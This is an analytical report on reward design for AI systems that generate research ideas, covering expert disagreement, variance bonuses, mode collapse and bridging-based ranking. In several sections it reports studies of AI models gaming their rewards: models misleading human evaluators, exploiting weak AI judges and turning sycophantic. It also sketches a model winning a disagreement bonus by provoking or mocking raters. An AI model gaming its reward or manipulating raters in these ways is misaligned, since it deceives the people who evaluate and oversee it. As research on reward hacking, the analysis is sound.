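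In training, that luck evens out over thousands of ratings. X averages 5 and Y averages 6, so training keeps moving the model toward Y. If the model starts out proposing both equally often, the formula gives X a final share of 27 percent when β is 1 and 0.7 percent when β is 0.2. With no penalty, X's share keeps falling until the model practically never proposes it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not change.

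A funder can also reverse course more easily than a developer. If an experiment showed that the optimists were right, the funder could support more X proposals the following year, because people would still be writing them. The developer would have to collect new ratings and retrain a model that had stopped producing X.

The outcome also depends heavily on who the raters are. X's average reaches 6 when two-thirds of them are optimists. If 70 percent are, X averages 6.2 and training eliminates Y instead of X. So a modest change in who is recruited could change which kind of alignment research the system proposes.

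Moving toward Y makes sense for a developer who can pursue only one idea and trusts both schools equally, since that developer should prefer the 6 to the 5. But a developer who can pursue many ideas and needs only one to work loses out by moving toward Y.

### A collapse in practice

Something similar happened in a Stanford experiment, although the reward came from test results instead of ratings. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose ways to improve the training of other models. An automated system turned each idea into code and ran it. The reward was the idea's measured performance, or zero if the code failed.

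The average reward rose. On one of the two tasks, improving a method for teaching mathematics to a small model, the average accuracy the ideas achieved increased from 25 to 34 percent, but the best idea in each round did not get better. On the other task, the number of ideas that were versions of two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 in the first round to 119 in the last.

The model's reasoning also became shorter over time. Longer reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas, which were more likely to fail when the system ran them, so simple ideas were safer. The team tried reducing the reward for ideas that resembled one another, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the early rounds.

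The experiment shows that training can eliminate most of a model's variety even when judges don't disagree. Averaging two schools' opinions would add to this existing pressure toward uniformity. The experiment used one fairly small model and a single prompt for each task, so it doesn't show how fast other systems would lose variety.

### What comparisons leave out

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of scores. Raters see two answers and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to assign numbers that predict their choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what happens when raters have different standards and the reward model can't distinguish one rater from another.

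In the example, half the raters are optimists who prefer X by two points, and half are skeptics who prefer Y by four. Comparisons don't record the size of a preference, so the reward model treats X and Y as equal. This helps X, which would have lost if the ratings had been averaged.

If we add a third type, Z, which both schools rate 5, Y beats Z every time, but X beats Z only among the optimists. Y now wins 75 percent of its comparisons with the other two types and X wins 50 percent, so Y gets the higher reward even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the usual method ranks options by this average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. As in Borda count elections, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

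Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a whole distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, so it would represent X's scores as a bell curve centered on 5, a score no one gave. Another version assigns a probability to each possible score and could show the two peaks at 2 and 8.

They tested both on a chatbot dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which for the reward models. When they trained the mean-and-variance version on only one kind of rating, the text of the answers explained at least 77 percent of the variation in predicted scores. On the combined data it explained 53 percent, a sign that the raters were applying different standards. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 25 percent of attempts to trick the chatbot. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted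 distribution reduced that to 13 percent, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

For chatbot safety, the low end of the rating distribution is the right end to use, because an answer that some raters consider dangerous probably shouldn't be sent. A developer looking for research ideas could use the high end, but that would still turn the distribution into one number. If the reward is the 90th percentile, X gets an 8 and Y gets a 6, and training drives out Y. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

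Comparisons also provide little information about the spread of ratings. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that different combinations of means and variances can predict the same choices. For example, raters will pick one proposal over another 76 percent of the time whether its mean score is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, or its mean is two points higher and both standard deviations are 2. Scores on a fixed scale avoid this problem if enough experts rate each proposal.

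### When reward models disagree

Some developers already train several reward models and subtract the disagreement among them from an answer's score. This is one defense against reward model mistakes, which a model in training will learn to exploit. If the reward model overrates long answers, for instance, the answers will get longer without getting better.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean offers limited protection against overoptimization, because the model being trained can still exploit one reward model that badly overrates an answer, even if the others are accurate.

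Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. If the possible rewards for an answer follow a normal distribution, the formula gives

adjusted reward = mean − variance / (2β)

The result approaches the lowest score as β shrinks to zero and the mean as β grows without limit. They also derive a version with a plus sign for cases where exploitation is not a concern. It has the same form as the variance bonus for research projects whose value multiplies with each extra point. For scores of 9, 5 and 4, a β of 5 gives 6.7 with the bonus and 5.3 with the penalty.

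But disagreement among reward models is different from disagreement among experts. Reward models trained on the same ratings differ mainly where ratings are scarce. After training on thousands of ratings of X, the models would all predict an average close to 5. The variance of their predictions would be near zero even though the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 3, so a penalty or bonus based on that variance would not affect X.

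The penalty would fall on unfamiliar ideas instead. If a proposal is unlike any the experts have rated, the reward models may score it 8, 5 and 3, even if every expert would rate it highly. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports a possible sign of this in a summarization task. The penalty prevented exploitation of the reward models and improved the summaries overall, but it may also have kept the model from exploring unfamiliar outputs, good or bad. A developer who wants novel research could have experts rate the proposals on which the reward models differ most, then retrain the models on those ratings.

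Collecting more ratings can measure a dispute between schools of thought more precisely, but can't settle it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that when mental-health experts rated AI responses for safety, their disagreements reflected different clinical philosophies, which averaging could not resolve.

Some methods treat both kinds of disagreement alike. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts reward both for the system's own uncertainty and for variation among human raters. In tests with artificial noise in the ratings, the method kept safety violations close to zero. Discounting makes sense there because the added variation is error. In the case of the two schools, X already has the lower mean, and discounting would penalize it further for being contested.

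### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Another approach is to have the model make several attempts and reward it for the best one, instead of scoring each proposal separately. Matrenok and colleagues studied this in mathematics and programming. Ordinary training in these fields makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but it often reduces the range of problems they can solve when given many tries.

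For problems with right and wrong answers, they show that rewarding the best of k attempts is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary reward by k(1 − p)^(k − 1), where p is the model's chance of success at the end of training. With four attempts, the multiplier is about 2.9 if the model succeeds 10 percent of the time and 0.004 if it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Once a model nearly always succeeds, training puts almost no pressure on it to become more uniform.

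The same mathematics applies to X and Y if the reward is still the experts' average. Suppose a fifth of the model's proposals are X. Under ordinary training, eliminating them raises the average reward by 0.2 points. When only the best of four proposals counts, X proposals lower the reward only if all four are X. This happens 0.16 percent of the time, so eliminating X raises the average reward by 0.0016 points. The table shows X's final share of proposals if it starts at half.

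| Strength of penalty (β) | Ordinary training | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 28% |

Training on the best of four barely changes how often the model proposes X. If X made up 1 percent of the starting model's proposals, it would stay at about 1 percent. Raising that share requires keeping the two schools' scores separate.

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do that. The model writes a set of answers, and each answer gets several scores. The method draws random weights for the scores, finds the answer with the highest weighted score, and repeats this with other weights. The set's reward is the average of these highest scores.

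With one score from each school, X is the best answer whenever the optimists' weight exceeds two-thirds. If all weights are equally likely, a set containing both X and Y earns an average of 6.33 and a set containing only Y earns 6, so the model gains by proposing both. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that adding a new answer to the set always increases the reward if that answer would be best under some range of weights.

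The tests covered mazes, multi-step questions, tool use and programming. The method matched or beat the strongest methods that use a single score, and its lead grew with the number of answers to choose from. These tasks have measurable results, so the tests don't show how the method would work with experts' opinions. The developer would also have to know which school each rater belongs to, and a school that nobody had identified would get no separate score.

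A developer could also train a separate system for each school. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did something similar for individual raters. Two PhD researchers and three AI models each rated 2,000 research ideas. The team trained one reward model on each rater's scores, then used it to train an idea generator for that rater. Another model first rewrote every idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording would not earn reward.

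Across 60 comparisons, the two PhD researchers preferred the ideas from their own generator to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, 36 times. A result at least that good would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. The two researchers had similar tastes, since the reward model trained on one ranked about 75 percent of the other's pairs correctly, so the study provides little evidence about raters from opposed schools of thought. The reward models trained on the AI raters' scores did much worse, predicting 46 to 67 percent of the PhD researchers' choices correctly. Replacing expert raters with AI models to save money could therefore remove the experts' views altogether.

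If each school has its own system, X survives because the optimists' system isn't trained on the skeptics' ratings. Someone still has to decide how many of each system's ideas to pursue, but this is a funding decision, and the developer can change it without retraining any system.

### Can experts tell which ideas will work?

All these methods assume that at least one school's ratings contain useful information. Research on AI-generated ideas gives some reason to doubt that experts can judge an idea well before anyone has tried it.

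In a Stanford study, experts who didn't know where the ideas came from rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas written by other experts. But according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the raters agreed with one another only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Before any training on ratings, only about 200 of the AI system's 4,000 ideas were distinct.

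In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ratings predicted how well the ideas would turn out in practice. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, using 24 ideas from the AI system and 19 from experts. The researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average ratings on a ten-point scale.

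| Quality | AI ideas, before | Expert ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Expert ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

After testing, ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the expert ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but with only 43 ideas, chance could explain why they ended up behind. Ratings before and after testing were mostly only weakly correlated, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was negative. If a developer had used the first ratings as reward, training would have favored the AI ideas for a lead that disappeared when the ideas were tested.

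The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence about the quality of ideas from current systems. The difficulty of judging an untested idea has probably changed less.

Two newer projects use citations instead of expert ratings. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. Their best judge picked the more cited paper 83 percent of the time, up from 70 percent before training, and did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. They then used a similar judge to reward a model that proposes ideas, scoring each idea by how often the judge preferred it to others written for the same request. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan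 (2026) similarly trained an idea generator on predicted citations. Both teams report better ideas, but they estimated the ideas' impact instead of observing it.

Citations reflect what happened after publication, which is an advantage over a reviewer's first impression. But they pool the opinions of a whole field. An idea that only a small school takes up will have few citations even if that school is right, and highly novel papers tend to gather citations slowly. Training a model on citations could therefore drive out the same contested ideas as training it on average ratings.

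### How Anthropic scores automated alignment research

Anthropic's published experiments avoid expert ratings by choosing problems with a measurable result. In Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Their score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the strong model recovered. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

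In a later Anthropic project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The agents applied the methods to small models and measured the results on three to five tests per fault. On each test, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, and the method's score is the geometric mean of those figures. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another scores 30 percent, less than one that closes 40 percent on both. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero.

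This is the reverse of a champion rule, and it is suitable here because a method that stops deception on only one test probably doesn't stop it in general. The agents use the score to guide their search but aren't trained on it, so a low score doesn't make an agent less likely to have similar ideas in another project.

The agents' ideas converged anyway. For flattery, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each fault. The agents also shared a leaderboard and could copy one another's code. Teams that explored more widely did not score better, so a narrow search may do little harm on well-defined problems.

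In two further runs, the agents could use a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from about 40 to 65 on a 100-point scale, and the methods did at least as well as before on the tests where the agents were trying to raise scores. In a separate audit of the models' behavior, the novel method led to much less power seeking than the usual one but more flattery.

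The best AI methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents made about 150 attempts at each fault, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

They also accept that their results may not extend to research that nobody can easily check, citing Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that training on human approval is dangerous for such research however the ratings are combined. Such training rewards research for looking right, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Ten papers from copies of one system may also share a hidden assumption that papers from ten independent laboratories would not. Keeping two schools' ratings separate would help if one school is right, but it wouldn't expose a mistake that both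 make.

No published experiment appears to have tested a reward that accounts for expert disagreement on alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest, for other purposes, testing models on finished research projects they haven't seen, and such projects could also be used to test this kind of reward. A developer could choose questions that divided researchers until later results settled them, and use a model whose training data ends before those results. Experts from both schools would rate proposals on similar disputes. One copy of the model would train on the average of their ratings, and another on the two schools' separate scores. Each copy would then make ten proposals for every test question, and the developer could count how often each copy's proposals included the approach that turned out to work.

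## Would rewarding disagreement produce controversy instead of insight?

Averaging expert ratings can train an AI system to stop proposing ideas that divide the experts. Adding a bonus for disagreement to the reward could counter this, but the system may then get a higher reward for annoying some experts than for pleasing all of them.

### Why a few detractors raise the reward

Suppose experts rate proposals from 1 to 10, and the reward is the mean rating plus k standard deviations. If a share p of the experts give a proposal a 10 and the rest give it a 1, the mean is 1 + 9p and the standard deviation is 9√(p(1 − p)), so

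reward = 1 + 9p + 9k√(p(1 − p))

If everyone gives a 10, the reward is 10. Setting the slope of the formula to zero gives the share that earns the most:

best p = ½ × (1 + 1/√(1 + k²))

The reward at that share is 5.5 + 4.5√(1 + k²). For every k above zero, the best share is below 1 and the reward is above 10.

| k | Best share of 10s | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 10.02 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 10.5 |
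| 1 | 85% | 11.9 |
| 2 | 72% | 15.6 |

No other set of ratings earns more, because the spread for a given mean is largest when every rating is either the lowest or the highest possible.

Even a tiny bonus has this effect because the first few detractors lower the mean much less than they raise the standard deviation. If every expert gives a 10 and then 1 percent of them switch to a 1, the mean falls by 0.09 but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.9.

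The bonus also raises the reward for mediocre work. A proposal that every expert rates 6 earns 6. If half the experts rate it 10 and half rate it 2, the mean is still 6, but with k = 1 the reward is 10, the same as if every expert rated it 10.

Rewarding the highest score avoids this problem, though it has other faults. A proposal earns 10 if any expert gives it a 10, and low scores from other experts neither lower nor raise that reward, so a system gains nothing by provoking disagreement.

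### Funding once and training thousands of times

A funder who adds a disagreement bonus chooses among proposals already written. Few of them will split reviewers in the way that earns the largest bonus, and scientists have good reason not to insult colleagues who may review them again. Applicants might still learn over several years which kinds of proposals win and adapt theirs.

A model in training would adapt to this reward much faster than researchers would, and the risk of offending colleagues wouldn't restrain it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a model's proposals would get the split of ratings that earns the highest reward when k = 1, and all the others would get unanimous 10s. A funder who reads 100 proposals will probably never see a divisive one. But if training multiplies each proposal's odds by exp(reward/β), with β = 0.2, divisive proposals will make up just over half of the model's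 output.

A system can split raters this way without having a better idea. If most raters are optimists about training AI researchers on checkable problems, adding mockery of the skeptics to a good proposal may keep the optimists' 10s and lower the skeptics' ratings to 1s. The system could also keep returning to questions that already divide the two groups, even if it has nothing new to add.

The little evidence available suggests that vague claims don't divide raters, even though each rater could read a different meaning into them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) examined statements from Pol.is, a platform where software groups people by how they vote on short statements. In four datasets, ambiguous statements won no more support across groups than clear ones, and sometimes less. In a separate set of group statements, highly ambiguous ones failed to win over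 opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic. A large disagreement bonus requires enthusiastic supporters, so training would probably favor provocative claims over vague ones.

### How raters could respond

As with a variance bonus on a panel of three, an opponent's lowest score can help a proposal when the bonus is k times the standard deviation. Suppose one of n raters gives a score z standard deviations below the mean, then lowers it by a small amount d. The mean falls by d/n and the standard deviation rises by about zd/n, so the reward rises whenever k × z is more than 1.

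For example, suppose k is 1 and nine raters' scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. If the tenth rater gives a 7, the reward is 8.9. A score of 1 raises it to 9.0, while a 5 lowers it to 8.8. An opponent would do the most damage by giving about a 5.

Once opponents learn that disagreement is rewarded, they will give middling scores, and the ratings will no longer show the disagreement the system was designed to find. Supporters can also manipulate the result by exaggerating their praise or asking a friend to give a 1.

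Plain averaging has the opposite problem. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) points out that when reviewers compete with the people they review, a dishonest reviewer gains by giving every rival the lowest score. A median limits both kinds of manipulation. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) proves that under a median rule, reviewers can't bring the result closer to their own opinion by misreporting it. If a reviewer's honest score is already below the median, lowering it further doesn't change the median. But a median also ignores a lone supporter, so it does little for contested ideas.

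### What social media ranking selects

Many social media platforms do something similar on a much larger scale by ranking posts by expected engagement, meaning the likes, replies, shares and viewing time a post is likely to get. An angry reply counts as engagement, so a post can rise by provoking people who hate it. The comparison is imperfect, because a post that everyone loves can also rank high.

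In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). One contained the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement algorithm would have shown, and the other the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Tweets in the engagement feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Political tweets in that feed also expressed more anger, by three-quarters of a standard deviation.

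Users wanted these political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, rating them 0.18 standard deviations lower, although they slightly preferred the engagement feed overall. A rule that counts strong reactions can therefore select material that users value less.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side. Asking people what they value can exclude dissent, much as averaging does when most raters belong to one school of thought.

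The effects on people's attitudes are less clear. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from switching off the ranking algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) reports that in a seven-week experiment on X, formerly Twitter, switching users to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made their political opinions more conservative, but had no detectable effect on partisanship. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment that reranked hostile and antidemocratic posts for 1,256 X users and changed their feelings toward the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale. For a developer choosing a reward, what the algorithm selects matters more than whether readers change their minds, and the evidence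 on selection is stronger.

### What models learn from raters

The feed experiments measured which existing posts an algorithm picks. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write new messages that would win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They told the models to be truthful, but misleading or harmful content still became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, though many of the increases were small. One model's social media posts won more approval, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. For the other model, that share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, so this kind of training doesn't always increase disinformation.

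Human raters are also vulnerable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval made a model's answers more convincing but hardly more correct. On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31 to 46 percent. In 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for a ChatGPT update that proved sycophantic. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

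AI judges can fail in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using a weak AI judge to check its answers against a list of criteria. Three stronger judges then reviewed the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which an independent judge's scores rose and then fell while the training judge's scores kept rising.

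These experiments rewarded ordinary approval, not disagreement, and models still found weaknesses in the raters. A disagreement bonus would add a weakness in the reward formula, which a model could exploit even if every rater were honest and careful.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

Some platforms instead favor posts that opposed groups both like, an approach researchers call bridging-based ranking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simple version that ranks each statement by its rate of agreement in the group that likes it least.

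Applying this to ratings would penalize contested research more than averaging does. Proposal X, which divided the optimists and the skeptics, would score 2 instead of its average of 5.

X's Community Notes is the largest example. Users write notes correcting misleading posts, and the system publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The system predicts each rating as

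overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of that support, and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. This rule does not reward provocation, but many accurate notes never appear. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report that 74 percent of accurate notes on election misinformation did not get enough agreement.

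The rule also depends on the system identifying which groups exist. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 percent of those near the middle of this second division but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from the middle. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a system with one viewpoint scale can't record that raters at one end of the second division supported them. A developer who sorted alignment researchers into two schools could overlook a third in the same way.

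Requiring broad agreement also gives small groups a veto. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Community Notes stopped publishing any helpful notes once about 12 percent of raters consistently marked them down.

Raters who hold a minority view may also stop saying what they think. In September 2022, Community Notes began to base users' privileges partly on how often their ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters aligned with the minority viewpoint then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among 1,202 users who were active both before and after the change, viewpoint became a weaker predictor of ratings. Twitter changed owners that October, so the policy may not explain the whole shift. The paper proposes giving more weight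 to raters whose judgments are consistent after allowing for viewpoint, even if they usually disagree with the majority.

Rewarding agreement across groups seems to reduce hostility slightly. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users over six months. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between users' feelings toward their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. The ranking closest to cross-group agreement, which showed political posts that a language model expected both parties to value, had no clear effect on polarization by itself. Rewarding cross-group agreement makes more sense for a shared safety standard, which needs broad acceptance, than for a search for ideas that most experts may be wrong about.

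### Which safeguards would help?

Limiting votes, for example by giving each expert one golden ticket, removes the incentive to provoke detractors and discourages experts from championing proposals too readily. But if a developer trains a reward model to predict who will use a ticket, the model can predict one for every proposal the system writes. To keep votes scarce, the developer would have to compare proposals within each batch and reward only the top few.

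Written reasons would let a developer ignore a 1 given because of an insult or a 10 given for flattery. Reasons are less useful as extra training material. El and Zou also trained their models to predict what the simulated audience thought of each message, and this did not reduce harmful content on average. They didn't test whether a person could use the reasons to filter out bad ratings, which seems more promising, though slow.

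Limiting the bonus for disagreement works only if the limit takes the right form. With k at 1 and the bonus capped at one point, a proposal still gains if about 1 percent of raters hate it, scoring 10.9. A small bonus based on variance is safer. When 1 percent of raters switch from a 10 to a 1, the variance rises by 0.8 and the mean falls by 0.09, so a bonus of 0.1 per unit of variance doesn't offset the loss. More generally, unanimous top marks still produce the best score if the weight on variance is less than 1 divided by the width of the scale, or 1/9 here. The weight that biomedical scientists seemed to want in Carson and colleagues' experiment, 0.1, is just below that limit. But a mediocre proposal could still gain by becoming divisive. Ratings split evenly between 10 and 2 would produce a score of 7.6, compared with 6 if everyone gave a 6.

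Correcting for noise means subtracting the disagreement that chance would produce. Without this correction, a bonus for disagreement rewards proposals that attract erratic scores. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes a similar "noisy-TV" problem in AI exploration, in which an agent rewarded for failing to predict what comes next gets stuck watching static. But the correction does not remove the reward for deliberate provocation, because a rater insulted by a proposal will probably give it the same low score next month.

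Fresh raters can reveal when a system has learned the old raters' quirks, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did. They can't fix a bad formula, because new experts who take offense at the same remark will produce the same bonus. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that even after a model was trained with a stronger judge, strong judges working without the list of criteria preferred the original model's answers. AI raters may also share a bias. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers preferred AI-written papers to human-written ones on the same topic in 66 percent of comparisons and the human-written papers in 26 percent.

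Where a test exists, later checks against results are the strongest safeguard. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that judges' scores and disagreements can't expose a mistake all the judges share without an outside standard or extra assumptions. A developer could also reward the amount by which a test reduces disagreement. Similarly, in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), an agent earns reward when several predictive models disagree, and the reward fades as the models learn from the same data. But experts may not converge as neatly as these models, and a system could learn to start trivial disputes that are easy to settle.

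The most promising use of disagreement is to choose which proposals to test, without making it part of the reward. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) came close to keeping disagreement out of the reward when they trained a small model to answer medical questions using scores from two AI judges. Training on the judges' average gave a test score of 0.307, compared with 0.338 for training on the better judge alone. The team then gave the roughly 5 percent of answers that most divided the judges the average reward of their batch, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged those answers. The score rose to 0.347. That is only slightly higher than the score from training on the better judge alone, and the team had tried several cutoffs for disagreement.

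Treating contested research proposals this way would remove both the direct penalty and the bonus, and the developer could then test some of them. Training might still reduce their share by encouraging other proposals, so the developer would have to monitor it.

The choice of tests also affects what the system learns. Suppose a proposal's reward is its test result if the developer tests it and its mean rating if not. Attracting controversy then raises the reward only for proposals that would do better in a test than in the ratings, and those are the ones most worth testing. An overrated proposal gets a higher reward by avoiding controversy, so the developer should also test some proposals at random, including ones that every expert likes. With money for 50 tests, the developer might test 40 disputed proposals and 10 chosen at random from the rest.
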